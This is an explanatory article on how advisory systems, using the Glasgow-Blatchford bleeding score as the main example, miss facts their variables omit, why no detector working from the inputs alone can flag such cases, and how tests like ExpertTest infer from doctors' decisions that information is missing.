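# How an advisory AI can notice that a case falls outside its variables

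## What it means for a case to fall outside a system's variables

An advisory system takes in facts about a case and returns a recommendation. Doctors, courts, banks and welfare offices use such systems, which range from a points table on a laminated card to a large language model. A system's schema is the fixed set of variables it takes as input and reasons over. A case falls outside the schema when the right advice depends on a fact that the schema has no variable for. The system still calculates an answer in the usual way from the variables it has, and that answer looks as firm as any other.

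The Glasgow-Blatchford score is a small and well-studied example. Emergency departments use it for people who may be bleeding from the oesophagus, stomach or duodenum. Blatchford, Murray and Blatchford (2000), in *A risk score to predict need for treatment for upper-gastrointestinal haemorrhage*, derived it by logistic regression from the data of 1,748 hospital patients. They wanted to predict who would need a transfusion or a procedure to stop the bleeding, bleed again, or die. The score has nine inputs:

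| Input | Points |
|---|---|
| Blood urea nitrogen (mg/dL), which rises when the gut digests blood | 18.2 to under 22.4: 2; 22.4 to under 28: 3; 28 to under 70: 4; 70 or more: 6 |
| Haemoglobin (g/dL) | Men: 12 to under 13: 1; 10 to under 12: 3; under 10: 6. Women: 10 to under 12: 1; under 10: 6 |
| Sex | None of its own; it selects the haemoglobin scale |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 100 to 109: 1; 90 to 99: 2; under 90: 3 |
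| Pulse | 100 or more: 1 |
| Melaena (black, tarry stool) | 1 |
| Syncope (fainting) | 2 |
| Liver disease | 2 |
| Heart failure | 2 |

Every other value earns 0, and the points add up to a total between 0 and 23. Laine, Barkun and colleagues (2021), in *ACG Clinical Guideline*, suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 go home with outpatient follow-up. They call the recommendation conditional and rate its evidence as very low quality. The international consensus in Guideline Central's *Management of Nonvariceal Upper Gastrointestinal Bleeding* (2019) also uses a cutoff of 1, while NICE, which writes clinical guidance for England, tells doctors to consider early discharge only at 0.

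The score identifies low-risk patients well. Stanley, Laine and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of risk scoring systems for patients presenting with upper gastrointestinal bleeding*, followed 3,012 patients at six hospitals. Of the 564 who scored 0 or 1, 3.4% needed treatment in hospital or died within 30 days, and only two died.

A hypothetical woman of 34 comes to the emergency department after vomiting a little blood. Her urea, haemoglobin and blood pressure earn no points, she has had no melaena and has not fainted, and her liver and heart are healthy. Her only point comes from her pulse of 104, so the American guideline suggests sending her home. But the score has no field for the apixaban, a blood thinner, that she takes because of an earlier clot in her leg, or for the fact that she is the only carer of a three-year-old.

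### Predictive and moral omissions

An omitted feature, which some papers call an unobservable, is a fact that affects which advice is right but that the schema has no variable for. The patient has two, and they matter in different ways.

The apixaban is a predictive omission, an omitted feature that changes how likely an outcome is. Blood thinners (anticoagulants) are known to make severe bleeding more likely, and *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives them as an example of what the score lacks. Nigam, Oakland and colleagues (2025), in *Acute upper gastrointestinal bleeding in the UK*, audited 5,141 cases from 2022 and found that patients on anticoagulants had 1.43 times the odds of dying in hospital (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.85). This figure is adjusted for age, haemoglobin, blood pressure, pulse and other illnesses.

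It is less clear how far this applies to a patient who scores 1. Most people in the audit were much sicker than she is, and people on anticoagulants differ from others in ways that a statistical adjustment can miss. The 2024 review *Evaluation and treatment of gastrointestinal bleeding in patients taking anticoagulants* still treats a score of 1 or less as the best cut-off for discharge, considered alongside the patient's clinical state. So the apixaban is a good reason for a doctor to look at the case again, but it may not reverse the advice.

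The child is a moral omission: an omitted feature that changes what ought to be done even if the prediction is right. A little arithmetic makes the difference plain. Let *p* be the chance that she will need hospital treatment, *H* the harm if that need arises at home, and *A* the burden of admitting her. Discharge is the better choice when

*p* × *H* < *A*.

At the 3.4% rate that Stanley and colleagues observed, admission becomes the better choice once the harm at home is about 29 times the burden of admission. A predictive omission changes *p*, while a moral omission leaves *p* unchanged and either changes *H* or *A* or involves something the formula has no term for, such as a patient's refusal to stay.

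Here the child raises both *H*, because a three-year-old would be alone with the patient if she collapsed at home in the night, and *A*, because somebody would have to take the child if she were admitted. This does not settle what to do, but it changes what the doctor needs to find out. Whether a neighbour can stay the night may matter more than another blood test. Some facts belong to both kinds. A parent with nobody to mind the child may also put off coming back when the bleeding restarts, which changes *p* as well.

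Laine and colleagues recognized much of this. Below their recommendation, they tell doctors to weigh the patient's age, other illnesses, reliability, social support and access to care after discharge. The points table includes none of these except two illnesses, liver disease and heart failure. Software that implements only the table and the threshold omits this advice.

### Unusual values, missing values and absent fields

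People often describe all sorts of trouble with inputs as "the system lacked the information". That runs together three situations which need different remedies.

An unusual value is still recorded in an existing field. Suppose the patient's pulse were 38, or her systolic pressure 240. Either number would alarm a nurse but earn 0 points, because the table gives points only for a fast pulse and a low pressure. Because the number is in the record, a program can still compare it with earlier patients' values.

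A missing value is an empty field. Nigam and colleagues could not compute the score for 14.4% of the patients in their audit. A program can easily detect a blank, but it can also easily mishandle one. If it treats "not measured" as "normal", a patient with no urea result gets the same 0 as a patient with a healthy one. A blank can also be informative. In the study by Stanley and colleagues, many patients lacked one of two rival scores, mostly because nobody had measured their albumin or performed an endoscopy. Only 27% of those patients needed hospital treatment or died, against 58% of the patients with complete data, presumably because doctors ordered fewer tests for people who looked well.

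None of the record's nine fields shows that the patient takes apixaban. All nine are filled with ordinary values, so the record is complete by the schema's standard. A second patient with the same nine values who doesn't take apixaban would have an identical record.

### Why schemas leave things out

A system may leave out a fact because it is rare. A regression on 1,748 patients cannot give a sensible weight to a fact that holds for only three of them, even if it is decisive for those three. The psychologist Paul Meehl called this a broken-leg case. But rare facts can become common. Anticoagulant use among UK patients with acute upper gastrointestinal bleeding rose from 13% in 2007 to 31% in 2022, according to Nigam and colleagues. The 2022 figure includes heparin given to people already in hospital, but among new admissions it was still 23.5%. An older score for the same condition, from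 *Risk assessment after acute upper gastrointestinal haemorrhage* (Rockall, Logan and colleagues, 1996), also has no term for anticoagulants in its final model. Leaving them out may suit today's patients less well than it suited those of the 1990s.

Other features are hard to code. Even the score's own yes-or-no fields show the difficulty: its original report did not define "hepatic disease" or "cardiac failure", and a later study had to supply definitions. "Social support" would be much worse. A fact that is easy to code may still be hard to get. Alur and colleagues point out that a patient who has had little contact with the health system may have no record of taking blood thinners at all, though a doctor could learn of it by asking. (Their main finding, that emergency physicians do draw on information the score lacks, comes up later.)

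A case can also fall outside a system's variables because of something nobody foresaw when the system was built. Apixaban and the other direct oral anticoagulants reached the market years after Blatchford and colleagues published the score in 2000. By 2022, 18% of the patients in the UK audit were taking one.

Finally, designers exclude some features on purpose, and race is the standard example. A hospital may leave race out of a risk score even where including it would improve the fit to past data. It may do so because those data reflect unequal treatment, or because it holds that patients with the same clinical findings should get the same care. Designers may also include such a feature deliberately, as the Glasgow-Blatchford score does with sex. A haemoglobin of 11 g/dL adds three points to a man's score and one point to a woman's.

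A system that warns about omitted features should handle deliberate exclusions separately. Suppose a program searches past cases for facts that would have improved its predictions, finds race among them, and tells the doctor that this case may turn on the patient's race. The warning encourages the doctor to make the adjustment that the designers removed, but by hand, with no agreed size and no audit. A warning about postcode or first language can have the same effect less visibly, because either can act as a proxy for race. The designers should keep a list of deliberate exclusions with the reason for each, and the system should send any evidence against an exclusion to the people responsible for the schema, not to the doctor. Those people may decide that the exclusion was a mistake, but they should make that decision openly and be able to defend it.

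### Whether the list could ever be complete

An obvious response is to add fields for anticoagulants, dependants, distance from the hospital, and so on until nothing relevant is left out. Philosophers disagree about whether that process could ever finish for the moral part of the advice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* traces this doubt to Aristotle, who thought that moral generalisations hold only for the most part and that no theory can fully deal with every particular case. The modern form is called moral particularism, and its best-known defender is Jonathan Dancy. Cullity's *Particularism and Moral Theory* states one version of it: no finite list of descriptive facts about a case, however long, is enough to guarantee that a particular moral verdict on it is correct. A philosopher can accept this and still believe in weaker principles,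 which say that certain facts always count in favour of a verdict without settling it. Dancy rejects those too. He thinks a fact that counts for an action in one case can count against it in another. For example, the patient's child is a reason to keep her in if she would otherwise be alone at home, and perhaps a reason to send her home if her sister is waiting there with the child.

Hooker (1999), in *Moral Particularism: Wrong and Bad*, opposes particularism but describes its appeal fairly: the best decisions often come from sensitive people who attend closely to details, every attempt to set out morality as strictly ranked rules has failed, and which consideration matters more seems to depend on the case.

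Generalists have two arguments that bear on advisory systems. Dancy states the first in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. An action is wrong because of its non-moral features, and good judges can detect those features and work out from them whether the action is wrong. Generalists infer that this ability must rest on some grasp, perhaps unspoken, of regularities that link non-moral features to moral verdicts, and that moral principles are statements of those regularities. The second argument concerns public trust. People use principles such as "keep your promises" and expect others to follow them, and a reviewer of *Ethics without Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that a complex society could sustain public trust without them. This worry has some force in a hospital, where patients can reasonably expect similar cases to get similar treatment.

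Settling this debate would not give anybody a complete set of fields. Suppose the generalists are right and morality comes down to a short list of principles, one of which is "do not endanger people who depend on you". Many different facts can make someone dependent, as with a toddler, a parent with dementia, or a lodger on home dialysis. The principles would still provide a good way to search for omissions, by taking each one in turn and checking which facts could make it apply. Particularists can use the same method, though they would not expect the list of principles to end. In 1993, Dancy described principles as reminders of the importance that a property can have, a sort of checklist against missing something.

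### Fixed fields and free text

Anyone can see what a fixed-field tool omits by comparing the case with its form. A language model has no form to compare against, but its input can include facts that no designer anticipated, such as a nurse's note that the patient takes apixaban and has a small child at home. A common design loses this advantage. The model reads the nurse's note only to fill in the nine fields, and the score then produces the advice without taking the apixaban into account.

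A language model that gives the advice itself can still go wrong in two ways. The user may never mention the child, in which case reading the text more carefully will not help, though asking a question might. Or the user may mention the child in a long note, between details about parking and the weather, and the model may overlook it.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested this sort of oversight with six models from 2024 and early 2025. The models and a group of lay people listed the morally relevant features of short stories, and several hundred other people judged the answers in pairs. On twelve stories from earlier research, no model did worse than the lay people and four did better. Such stories tend to make the relevant features easier to spot, because their writers have already cut irrelevant detail and chosen loaded words such as "steal". The researchers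 then wrote twelve new stories without the loaded words and with the relevant facts buried among irrelevant ones. On these, three of the six models did worse than the lay people.

The gaps were modest. For the weakest model, the estimate implies that judges would prefer the human answer about 59% of the time. The researchers had also picked the best of several human answers for each story, so the models were compared with better answers than the average person would give. The models are now old, and current ones may do much better. The comparison between the two sets of stories should stay relevant for longer. The same six models looked at least as good as people when someone else had already separated the relevant facts from the rest, which no one has done for a nurse's note.

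## What a system can and cannot detect from its own inputs

A nurse's note about apixaban is no help to a system that takes in only the nine fields of the Glasgow-Blatchford score. Suppose a hospital adds a detector to such a system: a program that checks each record and raises a flag when the case seems to fall outside the schema. The 34-year-old patient arrives on the same evening as another woman who has the same nine values and takes no blood thinner. The detector ought to flag the woman on apixaban and pass the other one. It can't, for the following reason:

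1. The detector works only from the system's inputs, so it is a function of them. Write *x* for the nine values and *d*(*x*) for the result, flag or no flag.
2. A function gives the same result whenever it gets the same input.
3. The two women have the same *x*.
4. So *d*(*x*) is the same for both, and the detector flags both women or neither.

This holds for any function *d*, whether it is a rule of thumb, a neural network, or a confidence score from the model that gives the advice. Randomness doesn't help, because a detector that flags some records at random gives both women the same chance of a flag. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) apply this reasoning to the Glasgow-Blatchford score itself in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*: "no function can distinguish patients who are observationally indistinguishable", meaning patients whose recorded inputs match.

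A version of the argument works without exact matches, which can be rare. The 2,893 emergency patients fell into 669 groups with identical inputs, about four patients to a group, and a system with hundreds of inputs may never see the same record twice. Suppose that patients on a blood thinner such as apixaban have the same combinations of recorded values, in the same proportions, as everyone else. Then anything calculated from those values is also distributed the same way in both groups. If the detector flags 4% of the patients who take the drug, it also flags 4% of those who don't, so a flag gives no information about the drug, even when every record is unique.

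### A thousand patients with the same record

An invented example shows how this can affect the advice. Of 1,000 patients with identical inputs, 30 take a blood thinner. "Risk" here means the chance of needing hospital treatment.

| Patients | Number | True risk | Expected to need treatment | Tool's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blood thinner | 970 | 2% | 19.4 | 2.54% |
| Blood thinner | 30 | 20% | 6 | 2.54% |
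| All | 1,000 | 2.54% | 25.4 | 2.54% |

The tool has to give all 1,000 patients the same estimate, and the best one available is the group average, 0.97 × 2% + 0.03 × 20% = 2.54%. This estimate is well calibrated for the group, meaning that patients need treatment about as often as the tool predicts. But it is slightly too high for the 970 and almost eight times too low for the 30 who take the drug. If the hospital admits patients whose estimated risk is above 5%, it sends all 1,000 home, including the 30 whose true risk is four times the threshold. About six of those 30 will need treatment. The hospital could lower the threshold or flag the whole group, but then it would check 33 patients for each one who takes the drug.

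The 20% figure is deliberately high. In the UK audit described earlier, patients on anticoagulants had 1.43 times the odds of dying. If their odds of needing treatment rose by the same factor, a 2% risk would become about 2.8%, and everybody would still rightly be sent home under the 5% rule. The argument shows only that the inputs cannot reveal which patients have an omitted feature, not that the feature matters a great deal.

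More data or a larger model would not help either. More patients with the same nine fields would make the estimated average of 2.54% more precise, and a larger model could represent more complicated functions of *x*, but any function of *x* gives the two women the same result. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) divides prediction error into two parts. Learning error is the gap between a model's prediction and the true average for people with the same recorded features. Irreducible error is the spread of outcomes around that average. More cases reduce learning error but not irreducible error, which can be reduced only by changing the task, such as by recording new features.

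Their example is a competition in which hundreds of researchers tried to predict American children's school grades at 15 from 12,942 survey features collected between birth and age nine. The best entry scored 0.19 on a scale where 0 means predicting the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction. It is hard to say how much of the shortfall was irreducible, because the researchers had only 2,121 children to learn from, so learning error was probably large too. Adding features can increase learning error, because it multiplies the number of distinct records a model has to learn about.

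### Why the error looks like chance

Researchers usually distinguish aleatoric uncertainty in a prediction, which comes from randomness in the outcome, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge of the right model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster. She has aleatoric uncertainty when she is very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, and epistemic uncertainty when she puts the chance at 20% based on little data.

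If *x* doesn't record that a patient takes a tablet every morning, the tablet's effect shows up as aleatoric uncertainty, even though taking it isn't random. Among patients with the same *x*, some need treatment and most don't, and *x* can't be used to tell them apart. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a die roll, which is random to someone who has measured nothing but would be predictable to someone who had measured every relevant physical quantity. What counts as chance therefore depends on which variables are recorded. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, gives the practical rule that collecting more samples reduces epistemic uncertainty, while measuring more features per sample reduces aleatoric uncertainty.

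Gruber and colleagues also give a formula for what an omitted variable *Z* adds. For patients with inputs *x* and outcome *Y*,

Var(*Y* | *x*) = average of Var(*Y* | *x*, *Z*) + average of [E(*Y* | *x*, *Z*) − E(*Y* | *x*)]².

The left side is the total variance that the tool faces. The right side is the variance that would remain if the tool had *Z*, plus the squared error from averaging over *Z*. With the invented numbers, this comes to 0.02475 = 0.02381 + 0.00094. The omission accounts for less than 4% of the total, so an analyst looking at overall error would hardly notice it. For the 30 patients on the drug, however, the true variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, more than six times the figure for the group. The tool therefore understates both their risk and its own uncertainty about them. Gruber and colleagues prove in general that this can happen.

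The labels are open to dispute. An analyst who had the drug field would call that 0.00094 epistemic, as Gruber and colleagues point out, and *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, concludes that nobody can separate the two kinds of uncertainty exactly. Changing the labels doesn't fix the detector, because an estimate of either kind that uses only *x* is still a function of *x*.

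A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several models, called an ensemble, and measure how much their predictions differ. Suppose each model estimates the group's risk from its own sample of 1,000 past patients. The estimates will typically be about half a percentage point away from 2.54%. With samples of 100,000, the gap shrinks to about a twentieth of a point. So more data brings the estimates closer together, around a number that is badly wrong for the woman on apixaban.

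*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) shows the same thing in a simulated task where three models predict how a block will move when a robot pushes it. The researchers gave the block a sudden shove. Before the shove appeared in the models' input images, prediction error rose to 11.2 times its level in an identical run without the shove. Disagreement among the models stayed at 1.00 times its normal level, as it had to, because their inputs had not changed.

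In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026), the hidden fact affects outcomes only in a region with no training data. Eight small neural networks predicted an outcome in that region. The uncertainty due to the hidden fact was 0.368 (in nats, a unit of information) throughout, while the networks' disagreement fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because they all converged on the same hedged prediction. The apixaban case is similar but not identical. Young's hidden fact is the same for every query, and a few observations from the missing region would reveal it, whereas blood thinner use varies from patient to patient. Both cases require a different kind of data, because more of the same is useless.

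### What the theory of out-of-distribution detection adds

An out-of-distribution detector looks for inputs unlike those in the training data, often by measuring their distance from that data. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that no algorithm can learn to do this from normal examples alone in every setting. One obstacle is overlap, where normal and abnormal cases can produce the same inputs. In the example, the overlap is complete if we treat patients on blood thinners as the abnormal cases.

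*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives more optimistic results for cases without overlap. It shows that a program can learn the task if a clear gap separates normal inputs from abnormal ones, or if the two don't overlap and one of their distributions is smooth enough. A detector for bizarre blood pressures might meet these conditions. The paper's definition of "learnable" can even cover some overlapping cases, because it requires only that the detector approach the lowest error rate any detector could achieve. For the 1,000 patients, a detector achieves that rate by flagging nobody, which makes it wrong about 3% of them.

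### Ways around the argument

The argument assumes that the system receives the same inputs for both patients and that the detector has no other information. Designers can try to make either assumption false.

Omitted features are often correlated with recorded variables. For example, many people take a blood thinner for a heart-rhythm disorder, and such disorders are common in heart failure, which the score records. Suppose that 30% of the patients with a certain record took one. At the invented risks above, the group's average would be 7.4%, and the tool would advise admitting all of them. The average passes 5% once more than one patient in six takes the drug. This correlation protects patients whose records resemble those of other people on blood thinners, but not the 34-year-old, because her old leg clot does not affect any of the nine fields.

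A trace also has to affect the model's output. When Khan and Šiljak made the floor slippery in their simulation, a separate classifier could often detect from the images that something had changed. The prediction models did not use that evidence. Their error nearly tripled, while the disagreement among them fell by about a quarter. The researchers think this happened because friction had never varied in the training data, so nothing in training pushed the models to learn its signs. Similarly, a risk tool trained when few patients took blood thinners would have had little training data from which to learn the signs of their use.

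Free text and follow-up questions can reveal differences between two patients who match on all nine fields. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families in the grades study, deliberately including many whose children had done much better or worse than predicted. One girl, Lola, had done far better. An elderly neighbour had looked after her before school, and her grandparents had provided an address that got her into a better school. The survey had recorded none of this. The researchers did not find a short list of extra fields that would have greatly improved the predictions, which is a reason to ask open questions as well as lengthen the form.

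Asking questions has limits too. A boy called Charles got poor grades in the term that counted because he had moved his online schooling to the basement, where he played video games. That happened years after the survey data ended, so no question at age nine could have revealed it. The families also already knew the results they were explaining, so some of their explanations may rely heavily on hindsight.

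The people who use the system are another source of information. A doctor who hears about the apixaban at the bedside and overrules the advice supplies information from outside the nine fields. Alur and colleagues found signs that emergency physicians use such information, since their decisions helped predict outcomes even among patients with identical inputs.

Later outcomes can also help, but a routine accuracy check may miss the omission. In the example, about 25 of the 1,000 patients come back for treatment, as the tool predicted, so the check shows nothing wrong. Somebody would have to read the notes of those who came back to discover the omission. About six of the 25 would be taking a blood thinner, whereas fewer than one would be if the drug made no difference. Outcomes are more useful for detecting change. If the share of patients on blood thinners rose from 3% to 10%, about 38 in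 1,000 would need treatment, and staff could see that the tool had gone wrong before they knew why. Similarly, in the robot simulation, the gap between the predicted and observed scenes rose about fivefold after the shove, although disagreement had not changed.

Outcome records have gaps, however. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes the selective label problem: nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have offended if released. A similar problem arises in hospitals. If doctors already admit patients on blood thinners on their own initiative, few of those patients will be sent home, and a review of returning patients may miss the drug altogether.

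### Why a moral omission may leave no trace in outcomes

In their earlier paper, Alur and colleagues write the outcome as *Y* = *f*(*X*, *U*) + noise, where *X* is what the system records and *U* is what only the expert can observe. Apixaban belongs in *U* because it changes *Y*, the need for treatment. The patient's three-year-old may not affect *Y*.

Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 patients are the only carer of a small child and that their risk is the same as everyone else's. About one of the 25 patients who come back will then be a sole carer, as expected by chance, so the review that exposed the blood thinner would find nothing here. Adding a field for dependants wouldn't help, because a program that selects variables by how much they improve the prediction would drop it, which is the correct choice for predicting *Y*. If a mother collapses at home in front of her child, the hospital's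 data record only that one more patient needed treatment.

Past decisions may contain some evidence. If doctors keep sole carers in hospital more often than other patients with the same score, they presumably have a reason, but the data don't show whether it is concern for the child or a mistaken belief that these patients bleed more. *Man and machine* describes the same difficulty in court and calls it the omitted payoff problem. A judge's sentence normally reflects retribution and deterrence as well as the risk of reoffending, so it is a poor guide to what the judge predicted. Researchers can reduce the problem by studying decisions with a narrow legal purpose, such as bail hearings in which judges may consider only flight and rearrest, but discharge from an emergency department has no such narrow purpose.

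A hospital could start recording other outcomes, such as whether a child was left alone or a patient had to find emergency childcare. Those records might well show that the tool's advice works badly for sole carers. But somebody would first have to decide that the advice should take into account what happens to the child.

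## Finding omitted variables from what experts and users do

The people involved in a case often notice and act on facts that an advisory system's variables leave out. For example, a doctor admits only one of two patients whose records match, or a man pushes a robot's arm off its planned path. Actions like these can reveal that something is missing from the variables, even when nobody yet knows what it is.

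### Testing whether doctors use facts that the score lacks

Doctors' decisions vary for bad reasons as well as good ones. A doctor who admits only one of two patients with the same nine values may have heard that this patient takes apixaban, or she may have been tired. ExpertTest, a statistical procedure published by Alur and colleagues in 2023, uses later outcomes to distinguish between the two explanations.

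Let *X* be the nine inputs, *Ŷ* the doctor's decision (1 for admission, 0 for discharge) and *Y* the outcome (1 if the patient turned out to need the hospital, 0 if not). The null hypothesis is

*Y* ⟂ *Ŷ* | *X*,

which means that among patients with the same inputs, the doctor's decision gives no help in predicting the outcome. Decisions that vary because of tiredness fit this hypothesis. Decisions that vary because of apixaban don't, since the drug affects both the decision and the risk. The test has four steps:

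1. Pair up patients whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible, using each patient at most once.
2. Count the doctors' errors in these pairs. An error is an admission that proved unnecessary or a discharge that proved wrong.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two decisions but leave the outcomes where they are. Then count the errors again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, and find the share of shuffled versions with fewer errors than the real decisions. A tie counts as half.

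If the doctors had no useful extra information, their real decisions should do about as well as the shuffled ones. A very small share in step 4 is evidence that they had some.

Most pairs cannot affect the result. If the doctors admitted both patients, a swap changes nothing. If both patients needed the hospital, a swap only moves an error from one to the other. A pair matters only when one patient needed the hospital and the other didn't, and the doctors admitted one and discharged the other. In such a pair, the doctors' two decisions were either both right or both wrong.

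In the smallest run, with 100 pairs, only six pairs affected the result. The doctors were right in five and wrong in one. The result can be worked out by hand. Each of the six pairs is equally likely to be swapped or left alone, which gives 2⁶ = 64 equally likely patterns. A shuffled version beats the real decisions only if it swaps the wrong pair and none of the five right ones (1 pattern). It ties if it swaps none of the six (1 pattern), or the wrong pair and exactly one right pair (5 patterns). Counting ties as half gives 1 + 6/2 = 4 patterns, and 4/64 = 0.0625. Alur and colleagues reported 0.061 from 1,000 random shuffles.

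Their data covered 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding who came to three hospitals in one American health system between 2014 and 2018. A patient counted as needing the hospital if they had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be readmitted within 30 days. Larger runs gave clearer results:

| Pairs | Doctors right in both cases | Doctors wrong in both cases | Reported result |
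|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | under 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | under 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | under 0.001 |

With 1,000 shuffles, the test can't give a p-value below about 0.001. Counting patterns by hand for the 21-to-2 split gives a probability of roughly 2 in 100,000, so chance is a very poor explanation for the split.

A simple comparison of accuracy would have favored the formula. The doctors' decisions were right for 55% of patients, while a rule that admits everyone who scores above 7 was right for 79%. The doctors admitted 86% of patients, though only about 42% of all patients needed admission. That caution lowered their accuracy, but it also let them catch 99% of the patients who needed the hospital, against 73% for the rule. So a doctor can be less accurate than a formula and still have information that the formula lacks. The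 test result also doesn't depend on how much worse a wrong discharge is than an unnecessary admission, because every swap that changes the number of errors adds one of each type or removes one of each.

The result does not show that the missing information was about blood thinners, or even that it was outside the hospital's computer. The researchers matched patients on the score's bands, not on the raw measurements, so two men with haemoglobin of 10.1 and 11.9 count as identical. A doctor who worries more about the first man is using information that the score discards by rounding. The score also omits age, which is in every patient's record. The rounding and the omission of age could each explain part of the result, and a hospital could fix either without asking patients anything new.

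Two other conditions limit where the test works. First, the experts have to act on the omitted feature. If no doctor ever asked about blood thinners, the drug would affect outcomes but not decisions, and the test would find nothing. Second, the pairs have to be close. When two patients' inputs differ, a doctor may treat them differently because of that recorded difference, which can cause a false alarm. Alur and colleagues prove that the false alarm rate is at most

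α + [1 − (1 − ε)^*L*] + 1/(*K* + 1),

where α is the chosen significance level, *L* the number of pairs, *K* the number of shuffles, and ε the furthest that any pair departs from even odds between its real decisions and the swapped ones. With identical pairs ε is 0. With 100 pairs and an ε of only 0.001, the middle term already adds 9.5 percentage points. A tool with hundreds of inputs will have few close pairs, so this version of the test suits short forms better than long ones. One way round the problem is to match patients on the tool's output. Matching on the total score alone gave 21 to 3 at 500 pairs, but that supports a weaker conclusion, that the doctors had information missing from the total.

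### Finding the patients for whom a doctor's view helps

ExpertTest gives a single result for the whole hospital. A designer would also want to know for which patients the score's omissions matter most, so the system can send those cases to a doctor. Most of the 669 groups of patients with identical inputs are too small to show this because they contain only a handful of people.

In their 2024 paper, Alur and colleagues use larger groups. They choose a class of models that the hospital could realistically use. They call a group of patients indistinguishable if, even when the patients' records differ, no model in that class can usefully predict which of them will need the hospital. Formally, for every model *f* in the class, the covariance of *f*(*X*) and *Y* within the group must be at most α from zero, where α is small. The method then checks whether the doctors' decisions still predict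 outcomes within each group.

Suppose doctors admit 50 of 100 patients and discharge the other 50. Thirty of the admitted patients need hospital care, and so do 10 of the discharged ones. A model that cannot separate these patients gives everyone the average risk of 40%, which has a mean squared error of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Using the doctors' decisions, the hospital can predict 60% for the admitted and 20% for the discharged, which lowers the error to 0.20. The paper proves that the gain is at least four times the squared covariance between decision and outcome, up to an allowance for α. Here the covariance is 0.30 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10, and four times its square is 0.04, which equals the gain.

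The researchers applied this to the same bleeding patients. For their class of models they chose shallow regression trees, which sort patients with at most three yes-or-no splits in a row, and this produced seven groups. The doctors' decisions carried extra information in some of the groups, but the average benefit was small. On 724 patients held back for testing, adding the doctors' decisions lowered the mean squared error from 0.1442 to 0.1362, a difference that was not statistically significant. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which an omitted drug mattered a great deal to 30 patients but hardly changed the total error for 1,000.

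The groups can also be used to choose whether a doctor or the algorithm decides a case. Under one rule, doctors decided only in the group where their judgment added most, and the algorithm decided the other 86% of cases. With this rule, 53.6% of the patients who didn't need the hospital were admitted, compared with 77.0% when doctors decided every case. But the rule caught 97.4% of the patients who did need the hospital, below the 99% expected under guidelines, and the researchers warn that it may not be fit for real use.

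A rule like this lets a system flag a case even when nobody has identified the omitted feature. The flag is coarse because the system still can't distinguish two patients with the same nine values, but a doctor who sees them both can find out about the apixaban by talking to them.

### When the expert's action changes the outcome

ExpertTest treats a decision as a forecast, but many expert decisions are also meant to change the outcome, which makes them harder to interpret. Suppose a college advisor picks students by coin toss and draws up a degree plan for each, and the plans help all of them. Students with plans will do better than matching students without them, so the test will reject its null hypothesis even though the advisor used no private information.

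Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, prove that this problem has no purely statistical solution. They call an action expertly targeted when it helps the student, the advisor chose it because of a fact outside the algorithm's data, and it helps more because of that fact. They construct two causal models that produce the same data on actions and outcomes, though only one contains expert targeting. No test on those data can tell the models apart, however many students they cover.

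The same worry applies, though less strongly, to the bleeding study. The emergency doctor chose whether to admit the patient, but a specialist usually decided on any procedure later, so the emergency doctor could not directly make their own forecast come true. However, a patient had to be in the hospital to have the procedure. A patient who was sent home and stopped bleeding without treatment counted as not needing the hospital, but if admitted, the same patient might have had the procedure and counted as needing it. This could make the doctors look somewhat better informed than they were.

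Schechtman and colleagues studied Georgia State University, where advisors in a randomised trial used software that warned them about students at risk. The trial raised the six-year graduation rate by 7%. The advisors logged 5,269 meetings and recorded which of 20 interventions they used in each. An adapted ExpertTest checked for both positive and negative links between interventions and outcomes, because advisors often help students who are in trouble, so good help can go along with bad grades. It found links for five interventions. Recommending a schedule and developing a degree plan predicted good outcomes, while correcting a schedule, warning about slow progress, and telling a student to book an appointment predicted bad ones.

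The researchers estimate that 67% of the advisors' interventions were "potentially" expertly targeted. That estimate is generous because it counts every use of the five interventions (5,615 of 8,385), including uses that may have been routine. The corrected *p*-values also lie between 0.04 and 0.05, close to the usual cutoff. And the researchers matched students on what the university knew when they enrolled, so an advisor who only reacted to last term's grades, which software can also read, could pass the test.

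The advisors' written notes are the more useful evidence for finding omitted variables, because they contain the reasons. One student had a health condition and needed classrooms close together, another had no permanent home, and a third was at college mainly to please a father who had never been able to go. The researchers found a wide range of such reasons and doubt that a few extra fields would capture them. Some would be easy to record, though, such as missed appointments, which a computer can count. In 109 notes, an advisor told a student to book an appointment because the student had been out of touch, often after missing an earlier one.

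The notes also revealed misleading correlations. Students who received a recommended schedule were more likely to return the next term, but many of them had asked for the schedule, presumably because they already planned to return.

A hospital could combine the two methods with little work. In the run with 500 pairs, only 23 pairs affected the result. A reviewer could read the notes of the 46 patients in those pairs and, for each pair, list what the doctors knew about the admitted patient that the score did not include. If apixaban came up in several of the 21 pairs that the doctors got right, it would be a strong candidate for a new field. The hospital would need to check the list against the variables it had deliberately excluded, because the test gives the same result whether doctors use race or drug history.

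### Corrections that no hypothesis explains

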